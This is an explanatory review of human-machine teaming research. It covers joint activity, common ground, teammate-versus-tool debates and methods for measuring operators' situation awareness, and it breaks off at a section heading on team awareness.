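# Joint activity, situation awareness, trust and adjustable autonomy in human-machine teaming

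## What is human-machine teaming?

Human-machine teaming is the study and design of work that people and machines do together. Examples include a pilot flying alongside uncrewed aircraft and an operator sending a robot into a mine to look for survivors. The machines can be robots, vehicles, automated control systems, or software agents, which are programs that pursue a goal with some independence. Researchers also use the terms human-robot teaming, human-autonomy teaming and, increasingly, human-AI teaming, which overlap heavily in meaning.

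*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a scientific review by the US National Academies written with military operations in mind, uses interdependence to distinguish teammates from tools. A machine can belong to a team if it has its own role and if its work and the other members' work depend on each other. An infantry soldier depends on a rifle, a helmet and a map, but these are not considered teammates. A machine teammate does not have to resemble a person. People, search dogs and drones all took part in the response to the 2021 apartment building collapse in Surfside, Florida, and nobody expected the dogs or drones to search the way a person would.

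Some researchers dislike the word "team". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that it leads users to expect a perfect sidekick that designers cannot deliver. He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make it clear that the person is in control. The National Academies committee conceded that the AI systems of its day fell well short of being good teammates, but it kept the word as a target for designers. It denied that a teammate must have equal authority or that teaming means giving up human control. The two sides are partly addressing different concerns, since Shneiderman worries about the word's effect on users while the committee cares about its effect on research.

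### Replacing a person and sharing the work

The older view of machines at work is that they replace people. In a 1997 definition that the National Academies quote, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley described automation as a machine performing a function that a person used to perform. They added that what counts as automation will therefore change over time. Lifts, for example, once had attendants, but few people now think of pressing a lift button as using automation.

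Automating part of a job usually changes the rest of it. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, point out that automation usually turns the person into a supervisor, and that decades of research have found monitoring to be complicated work. In this arrangement, which engineers call supervisory control, the person sets the goals, watches whether operations are normal, and diagnoses and intervenes when they are not, while the automation handles moment-to-moment control. Roethlisberger and Dickson used the term "supervisory control" in 1934 for the division of labour among factory workers, and Thomas Sheridan and his co-authors applied it to people and automated systems in the 1970s.

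Teammates who share a task also need to tell each other things before being asked, as an experiment with remotely piloted aircraft shows. The National Academies committee describes how a software agent took one place in a crew of three. The agent could exchange messages with its two human crewmates in a restricted form of English, but it did not anticipate what they needed to know. They had to keep asking, and the crew processed its targets more slowly. The people then gradually picked up the agent's habits, and coordination broke down across the crew.

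### Automation and autonomy

Lyons and colleagues explain the difference between automation and autonomy with two aircraft. A pilot trusts an autopilot with their life, and sets a heading as casually as picking a floor in a lift. The same pilot would probably recoil if told that an autonomous drone will replace their wingman on a dangerous mission. The autopilot performs a narrow function that the pilot can easily check, but the drone would have to choose what to do in situations nobody had specified in advance, and the pilot would have to trust it to help when needed.

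Most definitions are similar. The National Academies define autonomous systems as those that can respond to situations their designers did not program or anticipate. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats autonomy as the part of automation that emphasises active decision making. In classical automation, engineers design the robot and its workspace together, so the robot meets few unexpected situations. An autonomous robot has to work in surroundings that its designers assumed much less about.

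Lyons and colleagues concede that, because machines run on algorithms, the distinction lies "in the eye of the human beholder". Engineers often ignore it. In *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) use "autonomy", "automation" and "automated partner" interchangeably and invite readers to choose whichever term they prefer.

Autonomy can also mean independence, which the National Academies committee divides into two questions: autonomy from whom, and autonomy to do what? A spacecraft component that shuts itself down when it detects a dangerous condition has high autonomy in this sense because it acts without waiting for approval, even though a preset response to a preset trigger would count as automation under the first definition. A person who may act only on orders has low autonomy, however intelligent they are. This second meaning matters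 more for teaming than the first, which concerns capability, because during a task people can change what a machine may do without asking but can seldom change what it is capable of.

### A robot in a damaged building

Suppose an explosion has brought down part of a three-storey office block. An operator sits in a van outside with a screen and a hand controller. A tracked robot with a camera, a heat sensor and a radio link is on the ground floor. The two are looking for survivors.

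Real systems work much like this invented case. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, describe a team of search robots whose operator could drive them by hand, give them points to reach, steer their priorities while they explored, or leave them alone. The robots' detectors raised many false alarms, so the operator checked each reported find before submitting it.

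Five concepts from the research literature apply to the operator and the robot:

- **Joint activity** is what the two are doing together. The robot's route depends on which rooms the operator marks as urgent, and the operator's next choice depends on what the robot sends back.
- **Situation awareness** is what the operator knows: where the robot is, what a tilting floor means, and that the radio link will probably fail behind the next wall.
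- **Level of automation** is how much the robot decides. It steers around rubble by itself, but it only proposes that a warm shape is a person, and the operator confirms or rejects the proposal.
- **Trust** is the operator's willingness to risk missing a survivor on the strength of the robot's search. Actually leaving a room unchecked is reliance, and an operator with forty rooms and one hour may rely on a robot without trusting it much.
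- **Adjustable autonomy** concerns changes to what the robot may do by itself. At the stairwell the operator may take over the steering, or the robot may stop and hand it over, and the designers must settle who may start such a change.

Suppose the radio then fails for two minutes. The robot searches three rooms during the outage and reports them empty when the link returns. The operator did not see the search and must decide whether to send the robot back. That decision depends on how much the robot decided alone, what the operator can reconstruct of those two minutes, how far they trust the heat sensor in a hot building, and whether they can still redirect the robot. Psychologists who study awareness and psychologists who study trust could each write about this decision, and might not cite each other's work.

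### Where the vocabulary came from

Papers on these concepts might not cite each other because the concepts come from different fields. Joint activity comes from linguistics, where Herbert Clark studied how speakers and listeners coordinate a conversation. Common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that the parties share and rely on, also comes from linguistics. Situation awareness comes from aviation psychology and the problem of pilots who lose track of what is happening around them. The National Academies use Mica Endsley's 1988 definition. Levels of automation come from supervisory control, particularly work that Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978.

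The concept of trust came from organisational psychologists, who studied why people in a workplace make themselves vulnerable to one another. Human factors researchers later adapted it to machines. Adjustable autonomy came from robotics and software agents, whose builders had to decide when a program should act on its own and when it should request human input.

Each group has its own terms for whether the parties understand one another. The National Academies glossary entry for common ground refers readers to "shared situation awareness" and "shared mental models". The glossary defines transparency as a system's understandability and predictability, while McDermott and colleagues treat predictability as a forward-looking extension of observability, which they explain in terms of transparency. The terms for changing a machine's autonomy are no more consistent. In the glossary, automation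 is "adaptable" if the person changes its level and "adaptive" if the change is automatic, and "flexible autonomy" covers both.

Researchers give one phenomenon several names and then fail to find each other's results, which *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* (Berretta, Tausch and colleagues, 2023) calls the jangle fallacy. The paper also notes the opposite problem with "autonomy", which readers can take to mean the person's autonomy, the machine's, or a property of the relationship between them.

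Clearer definitions would make the terms less confusing, but they would not settle whether joint activity, situation awareness, level of automation, trust and adjustable autonomy are five separate subjects or five views of one. The answer matters for design. If they are separate, an engineer can improve the operator's display now and deal with trust later. If they are views of one subject, changing one will change the others, and an experiment that measures only one may miss harm to the rest. One result that Lyons and colleagues cite hints at the second possibility. When a route planner showed people its reasons for redirecting a drone, they complied twice as often, and an earlier correlation between their trust and their compliance disappeared. Changing what people could see had altered the relationship between trust and reliance. A single experiment is not enough to support a theory that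 unites the five, but Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw have proposed one, in which interdependence connects the other ideas.

### The kinds of evidence

Most of what researchers know about these concepts comes from experiments in simulators and games. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) lists test environments that range from the video game *Minecraft* to a high-precision simulation of an F-16 fighter. Experimenters can assign people to conditions at random and make the machine fail at the same moment for every participant. This is the best way to find out what causes what, but it makes the experiments less realistic. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) examined 54 experiments on human-AI teams and found that 29 used a purpose-built experiment or simulation and 17 used a commercial game. The teams usually consisted of one person and one AI system. In 18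 of the studies, the person's role was to accept or reject the machine's recommendation and make the final decision, which is a limited form of teamwork.

*Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 people doing the same job, half of them in real university buildings and half in an on-screen copy. They had two patrolling robots to help them stop intruders from hacking servers and keep the servers from overheating. Performance, trust and situation awareness did not differ significantly between the groups, but the groups behaved differently. People in the real buildings mostly stayed in the monitoring room, and one called the robots "glorified security cameras". People at the screen patrolled more and tended to speak of the robots as assistants. They also reported more mental demand and less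 physical demand, and better situation awareness went with better performance only in their group. With 14 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in the scores, so the similar averages are weak evidence that simulators are faithful. The difference in strategy is more informative, though the researchers who coded the interviews knew which group each person was in.

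Meta-analyses statistically pool the results of many experiments. They can detect an effect that each study was too small to establish, and can show whether its size varies with factors such as the kind of task. They work only if the studies measured comparable things; otherwise, an average can be precise without describing any actual team. Hughes and Habli sorted their experiments into five main types of team and doubt that findings transfer from one type to another. In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 studies but decided against scoring their quality because the methods varied too much for any single scale.

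Robot competitions test complete systems on ground that their builders have not seen. In the final of the Subterranean Challenge, which the American defence research agency DARPA held in a Kentucky cavern in 2021, teams had an hour to locate 40 hidden objects to within five metres and could submit no more than 45 reports. The robots that Robinson and colleagues studied tied for the top score and came second on a tie-break, the time of the last detection. Competition results show how well a complete system performs, but they are a poor guide to why, because rival teams differ in their robots, software, screens and operators.

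Field studies give up some experimental control to test teams in real conditions. Robinson and colleagues kept more control than most by running 16 outdoor search missions, about ten hours in total, with the same team's robots, some with an operator and some without. The missions with an operator found more objects, covered more new ground and went longer between safety-related events. In routine conditions, missions with and without an operator were about equal in objects found and ground covered, which suggests that the operator helped mainly when something was difficult. Sixteen missions with one team's equipment don't show how far that holds for other robots.

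Of these sources, only accident reports describe events in which the stakes were fully real. Investigators can reconstruct minute by minute what a crew saw and did, and they find failures that no experimenter thought to stage or could have staged ethically. But investigators know the outcome, which makes a missed warning look more obvious than it was at the time. Accident reports alone also cannot give a rate of failure, because they leave out the flights on which another crew met the same fault and caught it.

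## What makes shared work a joint activity?

Herbert Clark's account of joint activity in *Using language* (1996) starts by comparing a piano solo with a duet. A pianist playing a Mozart sonata alone decides when to begin, how fast to go and when to play softly, while two pianists playing a Mozart duet have to make each of those decisions together. Clark imagines playing his half of the duet twice on an electronic keyboard, once alone and once with a friend. Someone listening to his half through earphones might not notice a difference, but only the second performance is part of a joint action, because his choices in it depend on his friend's.

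The same difficulty arises with machines. A search robot may drive an identical route with or without an operator, and a map of the route would not show whether there was one. The partners also do not have to do similar things. A customer who holds out a foot and the shop assistant who slips a shoe onto it are acting jointly.

### Signals and common ground

Clark argues that conversation is a joint action too, and that its parts come in pairs. The listener attends to the sounds the speaker makes, identifies the words the speaker chooses and understands what the speaker means. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) applies Clark's "joint action ladder" to any signal between people who work together. In this version, the partner must attend to the signal, perceive its content, understand it and act on it.

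A sensible action at the top of the ladder is good evidence that the lower steps succeeded, but it is risky to infer from a lower step that the higher ones succeeded. If an operator tells a search robot to take the stairwell next, a delivery receipt shows only that the message arrived. The robot turning towards the stairwell is much better evidence that it interpreted the instruction correctly.

Short signals work because the parties share common ground. Clark explains the idea with a father and son on a beach, looking at a conch shell. Each sees the shell, and each is aware that the other is looking at the same scene. In general, a proposition *p* is common ground for a group if there is some basis *b* for it that meets three conditions:

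1. Everyone in the group has the information that *b* holds.
2. *b* indicates to everyone that they all have this information.
3. *b* indicates to everyone that *p*.

In the beach example, *b* is the scene and *p* is that there is a shell between the two people. Many theorists prefer an endless series, in which each person knows *p*, each knows that each knows *p*, and so on. Clark (2025) argues in *Common Ground* that nobody could hold such a series in mind. Even if it stopped after four steps, two people would need 30 separate propositions and ten people would need more than 11,000.

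Each person has only their own belief about what the group shares, and that belief can be wrong. The father may think they agree that they are looking at a snail shell while the son thinks they agree that it is a conch. Neither will find out until one of them says something that puzzles the other. The second condition is often the weak one between an operator and a robot. An operator who marks a floor as unsafe on a shared map can see the mark, but has no good basis for treating the danger as common ground unless the display also shows that the robot's route planner is using the mark.

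Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, use "grounding" to mean the work of establishing that the other party has understood. People do more of it when drawing up a contract than when gossiping. *Interdependence as a Framework for Common Ground in Joint activity* points out that people learn grounding through a lifetime of social contact, whereas engineers have to design it into a robot.

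Some researchers doubt that common ground can explain this much. *The Trouble with Common Ground*, a commentary on research into mutual awareness at work, argues that Clark's model does not adequately explain how meaning emerges step by step as people interact. Carroll, Rosson and colleagues (2005) object that people doing realistically complex work share activities, not just concepts. They keep common ground as one part of a broader "activity awareness", which also covers communities of practice, social capital and human development. Klein and colleagues partly answer these objections by treating common ground as a continual process of testing and repair. The narrow notion is probably enough for a two-minute radio outage, but it is less convincing for a crew that has worked together for years.

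### What the partners owe each other

Conversation is a limited model for work that follows a plan or a leader, so Klein and colleagues also studied relay races, traffic and high-school football coaching. They set two criteria for joint activity: the parties must mean to cooperate, and what each one does must depend on what the others do. Two researchers who each write half a paper and then combine the halves have worked in parallel, so their work is not a joint activity.

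Joint activity also needs an agreement, usually unspoken, that Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact. Each party gives up some short-term goals, helps to repair misunderstandings, and tells the others before dropping out. In their example, Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, so he follows Alice's car, and she has to drive more slowly than usual and avoid complicated shortcuts. Suppose a third person arranged this and Bob is unsure whether Alice agreed to it. When she turns down several side streets, he may decide she is lost and stop following her, while she circles back to look for him.

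The parties must also be able to predict each other's actions. In a relay race, the waiting runner starts to accelerate before the baton arrives, and may start more slowly if the incoming runner looks tired. The parties must be able to redirect each other as conditions change. They must also maintain their common ground, which can be laborious when technology hides what a partner has noticed. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) describes an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had seen it, so he called to make sure.

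### How common ground breaks down

Klein and colleagues regard some loss of common ground as inevitable, and they describe one recurring form of it. One party believes the other has a piece of information. The other lacks it and doesn't know they are supposed to have it, so they don't ask, and the first party takes their silence as confirmation.

A simulator study by Nadine Sarter and David Woods, which Klein and colleagues recount, shows the pattern between pilots and a flight computer:

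1. Air traffic control clears the pilot to land on runway 24 left and sets altitude limits for several points on the way down. The pilot enters all of this into the computer.
2. Equipment fails on the ground, and control switches the landing to runway 24 right. The altitude limits still apply.
3. The pilot enters the new runway. The computer accepts it and starts to steer for it.
4. The same entry deletes the altitude limits, because the designers built the system that way. The pilot assumes that they are still in force.
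5. No message announces the deletion. The only sign is that two indications are missing from the display.
6. The aircraft descends towards a limit that the computer no longer holds, and will break it unless the pilot notices and intervenes.

Of 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed or understood what the computer had done, 12 noticed but could not recover before the aircraft broke the limits, and two recovered in time. The pilots saw that the computer had accepted the runway, which is evidence from low on the ladder, and inferred that it had also kept the limits. That inference would have been reasonable with a human copilot, who would know that changing the runway did not affect the limits.

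A warning message would fix this fault, but Klein and colleagues doubt that reporting back is a general solution, even between people, because people tend to report back only on points they already think are uncertain. They have more confidence in explaining the purpose of a request, but this helps only if the recipient can use the explanation, and the flight computer could not.

### Ten challenges for designers

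Klein, Woods and colleagues turned the requirements of joint activity into ten challenges for anyone building a machine that is to work with people.

Three of them concern goals and plans. The machine must be able to enter into a Basic Compact, which includes signalling when it cannot do its part. It must be able to help negotiate goals when the situation changes. Its planning software must also let people revise a plan as the work proceeds. Conventional planners are poorly suited to this because they take a set of goals and produce a plan as though it covered every situation.

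Two challenges are about understanding the partner. The machine needs a model of what its partners intend and whether they are in difficulty, and it must interpret their signals, including pauses and changes of pace. In 2004, few software agents could do this to any useful degree. Conversational AI can now do it for much of ordinary language, but a system that handles a typed request well may still be unable to detect that its operator has stopped looking at the screen.

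The machine must also be predictable and open to direction, and it must make its status and intentions clear. These demands can conflict with the previous pair. A machine that keeps adapting to its operator's habits becomes harder to predict, which may make the operator reluctant to adapt to it. Enforcing limits from outside the machine's program is a partial remedy, because people can then tighten them during the work without rewriting its code.

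The last two challenges are to help manage everyone's attention and to limit the effort that coordination takes. If ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot can compensate without any visible sign until it nears the limit of its authority, and then the crew has to take over a badly unbalanced aircraft. Alarms set at a fixed threshold, the usual answer, tend to sound too early or too late. A good human colleague mentions the trouble while it is still manageable, without reporting every gust.

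Klein, Woods and colleagues did not expect machines to meet all ten challenges in full. They thought agents might eventually join a team the way a young child or a novice can, understanding events literally and with little sense of nuance.

### Tests for teamwork

Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw treat teamwork as a special kind of joint activity. Their two basic tests for joint activity closely follow Klein and colleagues' criteria. The participants must intend to work together towards a common goal, and the way they carry out the work must make them interdependent. Several contrast cases show what each test excludes.

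| Activity | Do they intend to work towards a common goal? | Is the work interdependent? | Kind of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiking alone | No | No | Independent |
| Two opposing sports teams | No, each wants the other to lose | Yes | Competitive |
| A running club | They meet for company | Hardly, since each member does their own running | Social |
| Drivers on a busy road | No, they have separate destinations | Yes | Cooperation under shared rules |
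| A piano duet | Yes | Yes | Teamwork |

Johnson and Bradshaw then add that team members tend to have a shared group identity and a commitment to the group that can override personal preferences. These features distinguish a team from a customer and a shop assistant, who cooperate briefly on a sale and have few obligations to each other afterwards. The boundary between teamwork and other cooperation is loose. For example, two drivers who use eye contact and hand signals to change lanes safely are acting somewhat like a team.

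Klein and colleagues count traffic as joint activity, held together by a compact to follow the rules, although the drivers are strangers with no common goal. Johnson and Bradshaw also count competition, although opponents don't intend to help each other win. If both are right, an intention to work together cannot be a criterion for joint activity in general. It is simpler to define joint activity as mutual dependence over a sustained series of actions, and to require intention only for the narrower idea of teamwork. Under this definition, a search robot and its operator take part in joint activity whether or not the robot has intentions.

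### Can a machine intend and commit?

Whether the robot could also pass the intention test depends on what intending together involves. In Michael Bratman's 1992 account of shared cooperative activity, each party intends that they act together, through individual plans that fit together, and all of this is common knowledge between them. Each also responds to the other's intentions and actions, and is committed to the activity and to supporting the other in it. *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* lists Bratman's later conditions, one of which is that each party's intention depends on the other's intention continuing. Bratman builds all this from ordinary individual intentions and does not require mutual obligations.

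*Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) counts driving in a convoy as teamwork, but not driving in ordinary traffic, because the drivers in a convoy seem to act like a single agent with goals of its own. The members must know of each other's intentions and commitments. *A Reading of Philip R. Cohen and Hector J. Levesque's Teamwork* (Hoffman, 2003) emphasises that they must also be able to tell each other when the activity is over. The earlier *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) requires a team to "be aware of and care about" how the group effort is going.

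Margaret Gilbert's account is more demanding in another way because, as Bratman (2008) explains it, people who act together have a joint commitment that entitles each to hold the others accountable. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they may therefore rebuke a partner who neglects their role or keeps more than a fair share of the proceeds.

Definitions in the teaming literature are usually based only on what a party can do. *No AI Is an Island* (Johnson and Vera, 2019) defines "teaming intelligence" as the knowledge, skills and strategies for managing interdependence. A machine needs some representation of how the work depends on its partners, ways to exchange information with them, and a method for deciding what to share and when to ask for help. The National Academies similarly require a teammate to have its own role and do interdependent work. An engineer can test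 for all of these without first deciding whether the machine has a mind.

Engineers can also build machines that meet part of the stricter accounts. Cohen, Levesque and Nunes stated their theory in a formal logic, and by 2004 programmers had built software agents that used explicit models of shared intentions to notify one another of failures. A robot that reports that it is abandoning a room meets the observable part of Cohen and Levesque's requirement, but we cannot tell from its reports whether it cares about the search. Gilbert's requirement is the hardest to meet. An operator can swear at a robot for missing a survivor, but responsibility for the miss falls on the people who built it, deployed it or relied on it.

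Johnson and Bradshaw's commitment test is also hard to apply to machines, because it requires members to put the group above their own preferences. A robot with no preferences has nothing to give up, so either it passes trivially or the test doesn't apply. Group identity is just as hard to apply, because they treat it as something members perceive in themselves, which uniforms and mascots can only reinforce. On a strict reading of their tests, such a robot takes part in joint activity, but it is doubtful that it belongs to the team.

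### Teammate or tool?

According to Klein and colleagues' summary, William Clancey argues that machines coordinate too shallowly for the terms "teamwork" or "collaboration" and prefers to call them assistants. He holds that true collaboration requires the kind of consciousness that lets someone have a personal project as well as a job. Klein and colleagues agree that machines differ greatly from human partners, but they keep the terms because they may guide engineers towards systems that surprise people less often. They see no need to copy human teamwork in every detail, just as an aircraft does not need to flap its wings.

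Johnson and Vera defend teaming by arguing that designers who set out to replace people overlook how much supervision even sophisticated machines still need. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, also discusses machines that work "less like tools and more like teammates". These are good reasons to design for joint activity, but they don't answer Clancey's objection, which is about what machines are.

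They also do not resolve Ben Shneiderman's worry that the word "team" inflates users' expectations. The altitude-limit study shows how harmful such expectations can be, since the pilots relied on a memory that the computer did not have. But the pilots formed that expectation from working with the computer, so a different label might not have prevented it.

Clark's 2025 account helps to explain why. He thinks people deal with artificial agents by pretending that they are real agents of a nonstandard kind. A chatbot has no childhood, home town or profession, so people lack their usual grounds for guessing what they share with it. A nuclear physicist, for example, has no shared basis at first for assuming that it can discuss quarks as a colleague would. It may be able to, and a few questions would show whether it can. An operator should have more of a shared basis with a robot that has recorded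 their whole mission together, provided that the robot can use the record.

The dispute extends to office work. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 knowledge workers at Microsoft and surveyed another 1,534, of whom 732 rated a list of qualities for a human co-worker and 802 rated the same qualities for an AI. Respondents disagreed about whether an AI should be warm, take initiative or own the outcomes of its work. Choudhuri and colleagues also report criticism that describing AI use as collaboration hides the human labour behind AI systems and gives machines credit that belongs to people. They use "co-worker" for a practical role and warn that people and AI in that role do not have the same obligations.

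Staff at one company that sells AI are a narrow sample, and office software differs greatly from a robot in a damaged building. But the disagreement over owning outcomes, like Gilbert's account, concerns who answers for the work. Designers can build a machine that announces when it is dropping a task, but the organisation using it still has to name the person responsible for the result.

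## What is situation awareness, and how is it measured?

A person who is responsible for a machine's work needs to know what is happening. Human factors researchers call this knowledge situation awareness, and most use Mica Endsley's model, which has three levels. Perception is noticing the things that matter, comprehension is understanding what they mean for the task, and projection is predicting what will happen next.

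An aircraft's fuel system shows how the levels differ. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley (Tristan, not Mica) and Clark (2025) had people manage simulated tanks connected by pumps. Knowing that a pump is switched on is perception. Knowing whether a tank is filling or emptying is comprehension, because it depends on the combined effect of all the pumps connected to the tank. Expecting the tank to fall below its lower limit within 30 seconds is projection.

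Mica Endsley treats awareness as a state of knowledge, separate from the process of acquiring it and from the decisions that follow. A pilot can understand a situation perfectly and still choose badly, or misunderstand it and come to no harm. Critics think her three levels divide awareness too neatly. A rival model describes a continuous cycle in which people's expectations guide where they look, and what they see changes their expectations. The levels remain popular with experimenters partly because they are easy to turn into questions.

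### Knowing the surroundings and knowing the machine

Aviation psychologists also divide awareness by what it is about, distinguishing spatial awareness, system awareness (knowing what the automation is doing) and task awareness (knowing which jobs need attention). An operator may know exactly where a search robot is in a building without realising that it has stopped exploring and is returning to base.

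System awareness is especially difficult when a machine has several modes. *Behind Human Error*, in its chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, defines a mode error as an action appropriate to one mode but taken while the device is in another. For example, a cockpit dial might set the angle of descent in one mode and the rate of descent in another. A pilot enters "33", expecting a gentle descent of 3.3 degrees. If the dial is in the other mode, the aircraft descends at 3,300 feet per minute, which at a typical approach speed is about four times as fast as intended. The error requires both a pilot who has lost track of the mode and a dial on which one number has two meanings, so the chapter classes it as a breakdown of the human-machine system.

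Sarter and Woods (1993) studied such problems with airliners' flight computers, and titled one paper "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?" The pilots in their altitude-limit experiment had a similar gap in awareness. They knew their surroundings, but most did not learn in time what the computer had done. Automation that can change modes by itself makes such gaps more likely, because no action by the pilot marks the change. People also tend to lose track of a machine as it takes over more of the work.

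### Asking the operator

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley developed, tests what an operator knows during a simulated task:

1. Researchers analyse the task to establish what the operator needs to know, and write questions at each of the three levels.
2. The operator starts work. At an unpredictable moment, the experimenter freezes the simulation and blanks the displays.
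3. The operator answers a random selection of the questions from memory.
4. The researchers check the answers against the simulator's record or against experts who had full information. The simulation then resumes.
5. After several freezes, the researchers calculate the percentage of correct answers for each level or each question.

Here is an invented result from one freeze in a search-robot mission.

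| Level | Question | Operator's answer | Correct answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which room is the robot in? | 14 | 14 | 1 |
| Perception | Is the heat sensor on? | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Comprehension | Why has the robot stopped? | Rubble is blocking it | It is waiting for the operator to confirm a find | 0 |
| Comprehension | Does it have enough charge to get back? | Yes | Yes | 1 |
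| Projection | Which room will it enter next? | 15 | 16 | 0 |
| Projection | Will it lose radio contact within a minute? | No | Yes | 0 |

The operator scores 2 out of 2 for perception, 1 out of 2 for comprehension and 0 out of 2 for projection. Suppose that after three more freezes the totals are 7, 5 and 2 out of 8, or 88%, 63% and 25%. The overall score of 14 out of 24, or 58%, hides the most useful finding, which is that the operator knows what is there but not what will happen next. A display of the robot's planned route might help more than a sharper camera picture. But with only eight questions at each level, luck could explain much of the difference, so a real experiment would need many operators. It would also need to allow for guessing, since a person who knows nothing will get about half of the yes-or-no questions right.

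The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the simulation running and the displays visible. The experimenter signals that a question is waiting, the operator accepts it when ready, and the experimenter records whether the answer is right and how long it takes. The reasoning is that an operator doesn't have to memorise everything on a screen. Someone who knows where to find a robot's battery level has useful awareness even if they couldn't recall the figure, and should answer quickly. But operators can put off questions until they are less busy, so SPAM may not measure their awareness when it is worst.

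In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which dates from 1990, people rate themselves after the task. The short form has three ratings from 1 to 7: how much the situation demanded of their attention (*D*), how much attention they had to supply (*S*), and how well they understood the situation (*U*). The score is *U* − (*D* − *S*). Ratings of 6 for demand, 4 for supply and 5 for understanding give 5 − (6 − 4) = 3. SART takes little effort to administer and doesn't interrupt the task, but only one of the three ratings is about understanding, and people cannot report what they failed to notice.

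A search-robot experiment shows why the choice of measure matters. Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*, added indicators of radiation, sensor noise and signs of human activity to an operator's screen. The 14 people whose data they analysed reported less workload and more trust in their own awareness when they had the indicators. They also reacted faster when they needed to change the robot's level of autonomy, which suggests that the indicators drew their attention to changes. The number of victims found did not differ significantly. The researchers did not test what the participants knew, however, and the participants' greater confidence is not evidence that they were more aware of the situation.

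### How the measures compare

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) examined 14 earlier reviews, which covered at least 477 studies and 38 measurement tools. It tentatively recommends SAGAT, which freezes a task to ask questions, as the best current method. Much of the supporting evidence comes from Mica Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis. In 152 studies where theory predicted that awareness would differ between conditions, SAGAT detected a difference 85.5% of the time, rising to 94% in the 64 studies that used it as intended. The figure for SPAM, which asks questions while the task continues, was 64%. Although SAGAT interrupts the task, none of 11 studies found that it harmed performance or raised workload, while six of 15 found such an effect for SPAM.

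These figures probably overstate how well SAGAT works. Its inventor compiled them, and journals are more likely to publish experiments that find the expected difference. The calculation also assumes the theory's predictions are correct, so if a new display was expected to change awareness but didn't, a SAGAT result showing no difference would count as a failure. Evidence on SAGAT's reliability is also limited. One study of nursing students measured internal consistency, the extent to which answers to different questions rise and fall together, at between 0.37 and 0.72. Researchers usually want at least 0.7, although a test that covers unrelated facts about a patient might reasonably score lower.

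The evidence against self-rating is more consistent. Most studies found no significant correlation between SART and either SAGAT or SPAM. SART scores do correlate with people's confidence and workload, and people who have just succeeded may rate their awareness highly even if it was poor. If a display raises SART scores, it may only have made people feel better about the task, without improving their awareness.

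Salmon and colleagues point out in *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems* that choosing a measure also means choosing a theory. SAGAT assumes that awareness is knowledge in the operator's head, so it blanks the screens. SPAM allows part of that knowledge to stay on the screen. An experienced operator who relies on a well-organised display could do poorly on SAGAT and well on SPAM without either result being wrong.

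### Inferring awareness from behaviour and the body

Researchers can't pause a real flight to question the pilot, so they also look for indirect signs of awareness. They record whether an operator responds to a planted fault, or have trained observers rate the operator's behaviour. They also track eye movements, heart rate and brain activity. None of these measures directly shows what a person knows. A pilot can look straight at a mode indicator without taking it in, and a fast heartbeat may reflect stress. In *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues reviewed ten studies that compared eye tracking with SAGAT or a variant of it, and only four found a significant correlation. Three studies of electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, all found a correlation with answers to direct questions.

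Smith and his co-authors tested whether combining sensors would do better. Their 31 participants ran a simulated flight deck for 24 minutes. They watched dials, answered radio calls, managed fuel and took over the steering when the autopilot failed. The simulation froze 12 times, and each time the participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions from a bank of 91. Six sensors recorded brain activity (in two ways), eye movements, heart activity, breathing and sweating. The researchers then built statistical models to predict the awareness scores from the sensor data.

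Smith and colleagues tested the predictions on data the models had not seen, using Q², a measure on which a perfect prediction scores 1 and always guessing the average scores about 0. The main models scored 0.14 for perception, 0.00 for comprehension, 0.26 for projection and 0.36 for overall awareness (all three together). Giving each sensor its own model and combining their predictions raised the scores to 0.21, 0.29, 0.34 and 0.41. EEG and eye tracking were the most useful sensors, and using only those two gave a score of 0.48 for overall awareness. When the awareness scores were shuffled at random, the main models did worse than guessing the average, so the original results reflected a real pattern. They nevertheless concluded that the predictions might not yet be good enough to use during operations.

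The test was also easier than it looks, because the unseen data came from people whose other trials had been used to build the models, and each score was a running average over three trials, so neighbouring scores overlapped. The models could therefore have succeeded partly by learning which people tended to score well. The same team's follow-up, *Generalizing Predictive Models of Situation Awareness to Unseen Participants* (2025), supports this. When the researchers left a person out of the training data, the average error rose from 0.74 to 1.01 standard deviations for perception, from 0.76 to 1.06 for comprehension and from 0.69 to 0.92 for projection. Always guessing the average score would give an error of at most 1.0, so the models did worse than that for perception and comprehension. Adding information about each person's background reduced the errors, but for now a system of this kind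 needs to be trained on data from its own operator.

### Awareness across a team

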